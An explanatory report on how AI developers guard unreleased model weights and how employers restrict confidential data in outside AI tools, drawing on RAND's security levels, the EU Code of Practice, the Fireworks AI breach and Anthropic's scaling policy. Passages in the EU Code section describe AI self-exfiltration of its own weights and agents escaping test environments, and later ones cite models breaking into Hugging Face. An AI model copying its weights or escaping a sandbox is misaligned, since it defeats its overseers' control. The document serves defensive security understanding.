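# Company Rules on Access to Unreleased AI Model Weights and on Putting Confidential Data into Outside AI Tools

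## What the two rules protect and why they are hard to keep

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models limit which people and machines may access the files that hold those models (the weights rule). Many other employers forbid staff to put trade secrets or client information into AI tools that the employer has not approved (the data rule). The weights rule covers a few very large files inside a few companies, while the data rule covers almost anything an employee can type. An AI developer has reason to adopt both, since its own staff write code and memos that a rival would like to read.

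### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, and the computation adjusts the weights until the output becomes useful. Anyone who has the file of weights and knows the architecture (how the weights fit together) can run the model on their own hardware without asking the developer.

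A model's weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, notes that training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words once the weights are in hand. A thief would still need the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

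Once a copy of a model's weights is out, nobody can recall it. The evidence for this comes mostly from open-weight models, whose makers published the weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, points out that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. That stops many casual users, but not people who have already saved the file or put it up elsewhere. A company that serves a model from its own machines can also fix a flaw for every user at once, but it cannot force the fix onto copies that other people hold.

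A thief who has the weights can also get around the model's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, and filter its inputs and outputs. The filters run on the developer's servers, so a thief who takes only the weights leaves them behind. The refusals are part of the weights, but retraining the model on harmful examples (a form of fine-tuning) can undo much of that safety work. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing dangerous material from the data before training resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. They still judge it uncertain how well any such defence would hold up in a real attack.

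### "Unreleased", and three kinds of access

In this report, a model's weights are "unreleased" if the public cannot download them, even if millions of people use the model through a website. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, draws the same line. Companies that sign it agree to keep up their security measures until they publish the weights for download or securely delete them. After that, RAND notes, guarding any particular copy has no value.

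Anyone with read access to the weights can open or copy the file. Few people need that access, because most work with a model only requires running it. RAND's report suggests that developers can support this work through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

Customers pay to use the model, which means sending it requests and getting answers back. They don't receive the weights file, but a competitor can still reproduce some of the model's capabilities by collecting a large number of answers and training its own model on them, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). This is an accusation rather than a finding, and it could be entirely true even if no one copied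 any weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, covers a different kind of secret, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Such know-how is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in method halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year. Unlike a stolen weight file, which lets its holder run one model immediately, a stolen method helps its holder build many later models, provided the holder also has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Methods can also be short, and experts at the study's workshop warned that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

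The three overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But a company may give thousands of customers use of a model, tell hundreds of engineers how it works, and still let almost nobody read the file. The weights rule governs that last permission. An illustrative clause might run:

> No person, program or AI system may read, copy or move the weights of an unreleased model without written approval for a named task and a fixed period. Two authorised people must approve every copy. Weights must stay on machines listed in the company's register. Staff who need only the model's answers must use the served model. This clause applies until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes every copy.

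The clause mentions AI systems because some recent rules count a system with such access as an insider, alongside employees, contractors and partners. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports using two-person approval. The register follows the EU Code. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, developers under the Code record every device and location that stores parameters and prevent copying to unmanaged devices.

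### Confidential data and outside tools

Confidential data is a wider and vaguer category than weights. It includes trade secrets, such as source code, a chemical process or a pricing model, which are valuable because they are secret and which their holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It also includes information that belongs to somebody else, like a client's draft contract or a patient's file, and facts that will soon be public, like next week's financial results. An employee often has to judge which of these a given paragraph is, whereas a weight file requires no such judgement.

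A generative AI tool is software that produces text, code, images or similar output on request. It is an outside tool when another organisation runs it, so whatever an employee enters leaves the employer's systems. An employer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines sends no data out, which Bengio and colleagues list among the benefits of such models. When a developer publicly releases a model's weights, its rule on access to unreleased weights no longer applies to that model, and the release can make it easier for other employers to keep their rule on confidential data.

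Pasting text into a chatbot is the most familiar way to put confidential data into an outside AI tool, but people also upload files, record meetings, and connect AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to a mailbox or shared folder. The type of account also matters. A consumer account is a personal one on the provider's standard terms, while an enterprise account is bought by the employer under a contract covering confidentiality, how long the provider keeps the text, and whether the provider may use it for training. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that consumer services may store what staff enter or use it to improve the service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. "Shadow AI" is the usual name for AI tools that people use at work without their employer's approval.

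Employers who say that they "ban AI tools" may mean quite different things.

| Type of rule | What staff may do | What the employer must check |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Use no outside generative AI tool for work | Whether anyone connects to such a tool |
| Ban on certain data | Use outside tools, but never with listed kinds of data | What the text contains |
| List of approved tools | Use named tools and accounts, sometimes only for some kinds of data | Which tool and which account the text goes to |

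A total ban is the simplest rule to state, but people give up the most by obeying it because it also rules out harmless uses. A ban on certain data allows those uses, but each employee has to decide many times a day what the ban covers. Employers can back it with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which checks outgoing data for sensitive material and then warns the employee, blocks the transfer or logs it. A paraphrased business plan is hard for the software to detect because it has no fixed pattern. With a list of approved tools, the employer decides in advance what employees can use, but the list is hard to enforce when a consumer account and an enterprise account share the same web address, as they may.

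Most workable clauses combine the last two types:

> Staff may not enter trade secrets, client information, personal data or unpublished results into an AI tool that another organisation runs, unless the approved list names that tool and account type for that kind of data. "Enter" includes pasting, uploading, dictating, paraphrasing, and connecting a tool to a mailbox or folder. Anyone who breaks this rule by mistake must report it the same day.

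The duty to report is there because the employer will often have no other way of finding out.

### The harms behind each rule

Theft by a rival company or a foreign state is the main fear behind the weights rule. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that a thief bypasses the underlying research and could wipe out potentially years of technological advantage. "Years" looks high for a model already on sale, because Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. A patient rival could soon download something comparable. The estimate fits better if the thief is far behind that frontier, or if the developer has not yet shown the stolen model to anyone.

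The public has a stake in weight security because stolen models can be misused without safeguards. A criminal group with the weights of a very capable model could remove its refusals and run it unmonitored, free of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. Stealing a closed model adds little to this danger if an equally capable open-weight model exists, and the EU Code accordingly exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of one that anyone can download. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects the public for a limited time, until an equally capable open-weight model is available, and the developer has to protect each new model in the same way.

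The data rule mostly protects the employer. A competitor who learns a process or a price list gains an advantage at the employer's expense. The employer can also lose legal protection, because the law protects a trade secret only while its holder takes reasonable steps to guard it. A company that lets staff paste its secrets into any outside tool may struggle to show that it took those steps. A developer with lax controls on its model weights runs the same risk, since weights can also be trade secrets. The data rule also helps employers and staff meet their duties to other people. A lawyer who enters a client's document into a consumer chatbot may have broken a promise to the client even if no stranger ever reads it. The disclosure is itself the harm in such cases, which is one reason employers forbid the act instead of waiting for damage.

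### A large file and a small paragraph

A weight file's size is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, so a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes. Copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 44 hours. Copying a page of plain text, at around three kilobytes, takes about a quarter of a millisecond over the same connection.

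This difference affects how a company can enforce each rule. A two-day transfer leaves time for an alarm, and Anthropic has begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights so that copying them is slow and conspicuous. A limit strict enough to catch a page of text would stop ordinary work. Few people have a legitimate need to read the weights, so a developer can also examine each request. But nearly every office worker holds something confidential and can type it into an outside tool from a browser at work or, usually, from a phone that the employer does not control.

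The size of model weights protects them less than it might seem, though. A two-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket, so slow networks do little to stop someone with physical access to the machines. A developer that sells access to a model must also keep the weights loaded on servers that answer customers around the clock, and RAND lists this constant availability as a limit on how far a company can isolate them. Size does not protect the know-how behind a model at all, because an AI company's research notes are small files, much like a bank's client files.

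Motive plays a larger part in making the data rule hard to keep. People who break it are usually trying to finish a task, the tool helps, and they see no harm afterwards. The NCSC expects shadow AI to persist because staff adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them. It advises employers to reduce the practice, since they cannot realistically block every tool.

### What it means to say that a rule was followed

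A company that reports good compliance may mean that no breach happened, that it detected none, or that it has admitted none. Only the first is compliance, since the other two depend on how hard the company looked and how much it chose to disclose. If a company detects half of its breaches and discloses a fifth of those, ten breaches produce one public admission. A year with no disclosed breaches is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

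Published statements about weight theft can seem to conflict. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. More than a year earlier, RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a then-leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak by people who had legitimate access does not count as theft.

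Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, revised its account of a breach in the space of a month. Intruders used the company's internal credentials in early October 2026. In its first notice, on October 9, Fireworks confirmed access to secrets (the digital keys that let people and programs log in) but had found no sign that account or model data had leaked, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. On November 9 the company disclosed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. The DoNews report describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. This is close to a confirmed theft of unreleased weights, but the models were incomplete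 and belonged to customers, and the word "affected" does not establish whether the intruders took a usable copy.

The same intrusions also exposed ordinary office text. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how customers used its AI features, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks reported no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its model-running service, but Notion warned customers that the attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, most of which nobody could tie to a particular customer, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). An employee in one of those workspaces could have followed the data rule by using Notion with the employer's approval,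 and the intruders could still have obtained a conversation.

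## The written rules for unreleased weights: RAND's security levels and the EU Code of Practice

Much of the vocabulary for protecting weights comes from RAND's 2024 report, which set out a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5). The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses many of the same issues through commitments that companies sign, and it names the RAND report as one of the guides they can compare their own measures with.

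### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, which they call attack vectors. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others are work for spies or soldiers, such as planting a job candidate, extorting an employee or seizing the building. The researchers included an attack vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret. Outsiders can't check the claims about secret uses, but these support only a few advanced methods.

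The list is long because many of the routes are independent. A company can encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still lose them through a forgotten second copy. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by resources and ability, and each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each attack vector. For most vectors, they assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. By these estimates, eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A security team that has dealt only with criminals may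 never have had to consider those eight.

These scores are rough. The researchers combined experts' opinions into what they call a "center of mass", and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, since the public hears about only some attacks and states keep most of theirs secret. The scores also reflect what was feasible in 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially.

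Each security level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number. The levels cover software updates, suppliers, office security and much else, but the table below covers only access.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Who may reach the weights under RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Relevant groups of staff; a log records which account opened the weights and when |
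| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Relevant staff, which can mean a whole development team; weights stay on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | At most 100 people through an interface that limits output, 50 on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | As SL3, but the weights sit on physically separate machines, which no one or two people can reach without further approval |
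| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised staff on a completely isolated network, except where the company runs the model for customers |

The biggest change comes between SL2 and SL3. RAND acknowledges that SL2 leaves out insiders, though they are among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, a company assumes that the attacker may be an employee or may have taken over an employee's computer, and it restricts access so that neither could simply copy the weights. This is expensive and inconvenient. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, and SL4 calls for about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers.

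The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND took a position between them. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a company trying to would probably need help from national security agencies.

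### The main controls on access

A company first has to know where its weights are. At SL2 a researcher may still copy them to another server, as long as the company finds every copy and protects it to the same standard. At SL3 the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make further copies for themselves. The other controls depend on this knowledge, because an access list for one server does not protect a copy on another.

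RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 people were among the most disputed parts of its work. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The report contains no data that would settle this, and the right number probably depends on what "access" lets a person do. Twenty people who can each copy the whole file may well pose a greater danger than a hundred who can only run experiments on it. RAND also recommends that permissions expire, so that people who have moved to other work lose access unless they request it again.

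Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each request to copy the full weights, for example to open a new data centre, and they fix the number of copies in advance. At least two people must agree to any change to sensitive code. The rule about code matters as much as the rule about copies, because an engineer who can rewrite the software that guards the weights could copy them without approval. RAND warns against any feature that lets a user force a change through alone. At SL4, changes to sensitive code also wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls two employees' machines cannot propose and approve one overnight.

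At SL3, interfaces replace ordinary read access to the file, and RAND describes three kinds:

- **Reviewed functions.** The security team approves a small set of operations. Customers send text and receive text. Researchers who are training the model further can also send in numbers and receive the intermediate results that training requires.
- **Free code with limited output.** Researchers run whatever code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server lets only a small amount of data back out.
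- **An isolated room.** Engineers work with the weights freely on a computer or network with no outside connection, and guards or scanners make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

Reviewing the functions is hard because the team has to consider what a person could learn by calling a function many thousands of times, as well as what one call gives away. The isolated room is the most flexible of the three, but it is expensive and difficult to provide for many people at once. RAND notes that many existing ways of working fit none of the three, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Such software gives its user full access to the weights, so SL3 would make work harder for some people who study models to make them safer, unless somebody builds them new tools.

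At SL3, the company checks the background of every employee and repeats an extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains staff to report worrying behaviour. To support this training, RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. That is a fair argument for making it easy to report concerns, but most of the cases had no such warning on record. The figure also covers only people who were caught, and those who got away may have been better at hiding warning signs.

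Logging starts at SL1 with a record of which account opened the weights and when, which mainly helps a company reconstruct a theft. At SL2 the log accepts new entries but no edits, which stops an intruder from erasing evidence. At SL3 software searches the records for unusual patterns and staff read a sample. The company also tells employees that it is monitoring them, hoping to deter them. At SL4 hardware protects the log, so that even someone in full control of the software cannot alter it.

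### A worked example of an outbound limit

A company can also slow down everything that leaves the machines holding the weights. Take again an illustrative model with one trillion parameters and a file of 2 terabytes, and suppose that the company lets 20 gigabytes a day out of the system:

| What leaves (illustrative) | Size | Time at 20 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 100 days |
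| A copy a quarter of the size | 500 gigabytes | 25 days |
| A short document | 100 kilobytes | Less than half a second |

Under this limit, a thief would need more than three months of undisturbed copying to take the full file. Compressing the file would shorten that time, so RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. The limit doesn't protect the document, which could contain one of the methods covered in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

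RAND's own limits are far stricter than 20 gigabytes a day. For researchers who run free code at SL3, it suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the size of the weights per year. For the illustrative model, that is 20 gigabytes a year, so copying out the full file would take a century. At SL4, hardware limits every network connection to around 5% of the size of the weights per year, so copying out the full file would take 20 years.

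One of RAND's examples does not fit its own 1% rule, though. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with at most 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, which is 30% of the illustrative file. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who took over the quota system could act as all of them. The quota would work better with a cap on the total, which the 1% rule effectively sets.

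The experts also disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A small research team can probably work within a tight limit. A popular chatbot that sends out a million pages a day, at three kilobytes each, produces about 1.1 terabytes of text a year, roughly eleven times what a 5% limit would allow for the illustrative model. The company could spread the traffic over several installations, each with its own copy and limit, but it would then have more copies to guard. RAND concedes that setting the threshold needs more research.

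### What signatories of the EU Code commit to

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out duties to protect weights in Commitment 6 of its Safety and Security chapter and lists detailed measures in that chapter's Appendix 4. The chapter applies only to models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most advanced general-purpose models, whose abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. Signatories commit to adequate cybersecurity for these models and the buildings and machines that house them, starting during development, before release.

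The signatory first writes a Security Goal, which names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for attacks but no existing access to the target. RAND's SL3 should also stop criminal groups and insiders, so the Code's minimum goal is somewhere near SL3, although Commitment 6 sets no RAND level as a target. The signatory largely decides whether to defend against foreign states. However, it must cover "other expected threat actors" given its models' current and expected capabilities, which would make it hard to leave states out for a very capable model.

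Appendix 4 then gives a list of objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. For unreleased weights the signatory agrees to:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- control access on those devices and raise an alert if anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device, meaning one that the company does not administer;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a dedicated security chip;
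- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that keeps nothing after the power goes off;
- use confidential computing "as appropriate", a technique in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine while working on it;
- admit only the staff it needs to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and inspect them for unauthorised people and devices.

Encrypting a stored model protects it if someone steals the disk, but the model has to be decrypted before it can run. Confidential computing protects the model while it runs. Experts told RAND almost unanimously that it was the next step, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for routine use on the chips that run AI models. This may explain why the Code qualifies the measure with "as appropriate".

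The Code also limits who and what can reach the weights while the model is in use. The signatory authorises only the software and people that need access, enforces this with multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity), and reviews the authorisations at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools check each software interface to the weights for flaws. The signatory also hardens these interfaces, for example by limiting output, and limits how many people can bypass them.

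Several of the Code's measures concern insiders. The company checks the background of employees and contractors who have, or might obtain, permission to read or alter unreleased weights, or to use the systems that manage such permissions. It trains staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically tests their integrity. The Code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models and AI systems, so the company also has to guard against "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of storage. It runs the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model's code from reaching the rest of the network. Incidents in which AI agents have left their test environments make this risk less theoretical than it was when RAND wrote its report.

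The Code limits people's access to weights less strictly than RAND's SL3 does. Appendix 4 sets no maximum number of people with access, and it does not list approval by a second person among its measures. A signatory could let 300 engineers read the weights if it could show that each of them needed to and that the arrangement met its Security Goal. Signatories may also replace most of the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, and they may phase measures in as a model's capabilities grow. This flexibility makes sense because a fixed list would age quickly and companies build their systems differently. But it also makes a breach of the Code harder to prove, since disputes will often be about whether an alternative was good enough.

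### When the duties do not apply, and when they end

Commitment 6 does not cover a model that is inferior to one that anyone can download. If a rival releases a stronger model for download, the Code may no longer require a company to protect its own model, although the company will usually still want to guard it for commercial reasons.

Samwald and colleagues give no method in Commitment 6 for comparing models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than an open one at mathematics and languages but better at finding flaws in software. On a strict reading, the closed model is not inferior, so the duties continue. A company that preferred a looser reading could argue that its model is inferior on average across many tests. The strict reading fits the chapter's purpose better, because a thief who wants a hacking tool will not care about the average.

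For models that are not exempt, the duties end only when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A developer that takes a model off the market but keeps the weights in an archive must still list the archive in its register, encrypt the weights and control who can open them. Old copies deserve this attention because they are easy to forget and the staff who looked after them may have left.

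### Who checks, and what the Commission can do

RAND leaves each organisation to assess roughly where it stands against the security levels, and it calls its benchmarks neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that reports in 2026 that it has reached a certain level, or that it meets its own standard, as Anthropic does, is therefore assessing itself unless it names an outside reviewer. In 2024, RAND's experts generally understood that many organisations, including AI developers, had already put in place many of the measures at the lower levels, and no organisation could achieve SL5, so a particular company could be almost anywhere in between.

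The Code adds outside checks, but they are mostly confidential. Each signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the company's Security Goal, its security measures, how the measures meet the goal, and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The office receives it without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets. Appendix 4 includes independent security reviews, but chiefly for companies whose own expertise is inadequate. The AI Office can therefore judge developers' security better than any outsider can, but it has to rely heavily on the developers' own reports.

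The Code separately requires signatories to report stolen weights. A signatory that knows, or thinks it reasonably likely, that weights have left secure storage must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of it. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to the weights as well as their transfer, so a signatory cannot wait to report until it knows whether an intruder took a usable copy. Fireworks AI's notices left unclear whether an intruder had taken one.

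Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign if they offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and they have to show in some other way that they comply. The Code warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from leading developers, and thought it might shape practice elsewhere.

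New general-purpose models have had to comply with the AI Act since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission could not act against a provider until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. On 31 July 2026 the Commission confirmed that the AI Office would begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models two days later. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

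高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report on the Chinese business news site Yicai, matched the new powers to the articles of the Act:

| Article | What the Commission can do since 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, and obtain access to it if necessary |
| 93 | Order a provider to correct a failing |
| 101 | Fine a provider |

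The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million, which is possibly less than it spent training its best models. Losing access to the European market would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

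It is uncertain how much the AI Office will use these powers on weight security. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Under RAND's benchmark for SL4, a single company would employ almost three times as many people on security alone. A small unit can read reports and ask questions, but it cannot test every large developer's defences in depth, so it will depend on others to tell it about problems. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a second channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model and believe that its provider has neglected cybersecurity or other duties. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from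 a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The office may learn of stolen weights in the same way if a developer is slow to report the theft or never notices it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, gets around nearly all of these controls because it doesn't require access to the weights. The developer's register remains accurate, since nobody has made an unapproved copy. Limiting outbound data also does little, because the developer sells those answers.

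RAND lists distillation among its 38 attack vectors, beside model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's responses. RAND cites researchers who recovered part of a commercial language model this way in 2024. Its defences against both attacks begin at SL3, where the developer caps how much each account can draw from the model and looks for suspicious patterns. The developer also adds up requests across accounts, because an attacker can spread the work over many invented customers. It blocks requests it recognises as attacks and suspends the worst offenders. At SL4 it also makes small random changes to the model's output. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of the others in its benchmarks, because the field is young and methods change quickly.

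The cap on each account helps much more against extraction than against distillation. RAND estimates that at 100 tokens (fragments of words) per second, an attacker would probably need months to obtain all the weights. But a distiller needs only the model's answers, and one account running at that speed around the clock could collect about 6.5 million words of them a day. A much lower cap would also restrict large legitimate customers, whose traffic can look similar from outside.

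The EU Code defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, weights or associated assets from their secure storage (Samwald et al.). Answers that a customer has paid for do not seem to fit that definition, so a developer that discovered a large distillation campaign would probably not have to report it within five days as a theft of weights.

In a September 2026 advisory, US agencies accused six China-based companies of distillation. If they were right, the defences that mattered were checks on new accounts and the developers' ability to recognise one customer using many names. A developer can rule out distillation by outsiders only by giving them no answers from its models, and a company whose business is selling those answers can do that only with models it keeps for its own staff.

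## Anthropic's security standard, the dispute over it and the 2026 access to Mythos Preview

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary promise to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Later versions described a security standard for model weights in enough detail for outsiders to argue about whether the company was meeting it. In April 2026 people without permission gained access, through a contractor, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. They did not access the model's weights.

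### What the ASL-3 standard required

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's similarly numbered security levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in effect from 14 May 2025, required ASL-3 security for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If the company could not rule out that a model had one of these abilities, it would act as though the model had it. Later in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

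The standard asked for weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Anthropic then listed which attackers it meant:

| Possible thief | Did ASL-3 cover them in May 2025? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
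| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks on unknown flaws | No |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to control and monitor access to the weights, secure the software and hardware it used, and set traps for intruders. It expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work, compared with the 5% RAND suggests for SL3. It also had to document how its models would meet the same criteria on a partner's machines, a requirement that later became central to the dispute.

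Anthropic (2026) lists more concrete but non-binding plans from October 2024 on its policy page. Nobody would keep permanent high-level access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee would need a hardware key, a stated reason and approval. Researchers would get tools that did not expose the weights, and security staff would plant fake weights as bait. Most of these plans closely resemble RAND's advice for SL3.

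If Anthropic could not meet the standard for a model that needed it, the company would first look for a stopgap, such as moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If that failed, it would delete the weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, would have to order the deletion, but they also decided whether the company had met the standard. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

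### How the promise about insiders shrank

The exclusion of insiders with access to weights was new in May 2025. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

Version 2.2 replaced that sentence with a distinction based on access. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. The label is misleading, because an ordinary engineer with the right permission counts as sophisticated without any skill at theft. Under the new wording, ASL-3 covered attempted theft by a salesperson but not by an engineer who worked with the weights every day. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop people like that engineer.

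Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and gave two reasons in the policy's changelog. The first was that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals) was more likely than theft to lead to that. The few employees who might be able to steal a model therefore made little difference to that risk. The second reason was that the research risk came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

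The first reason is weaker than it looks. Few employees could steal the weights, but a single one who did and posted them online would give everybody a model without safeguards. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks are the more likely danger. That is a reason to work harder on preventing jailbreaks, but theft would still be harmful. Some critics also suspected that Anthropic had changed the footnote because it could not meet the old version in time for Opus 4. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Anthropic checking its wording closely before the standard took effect.

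### What the policy promises now

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, that under earlier versions the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that a developer who pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful rivals. It therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

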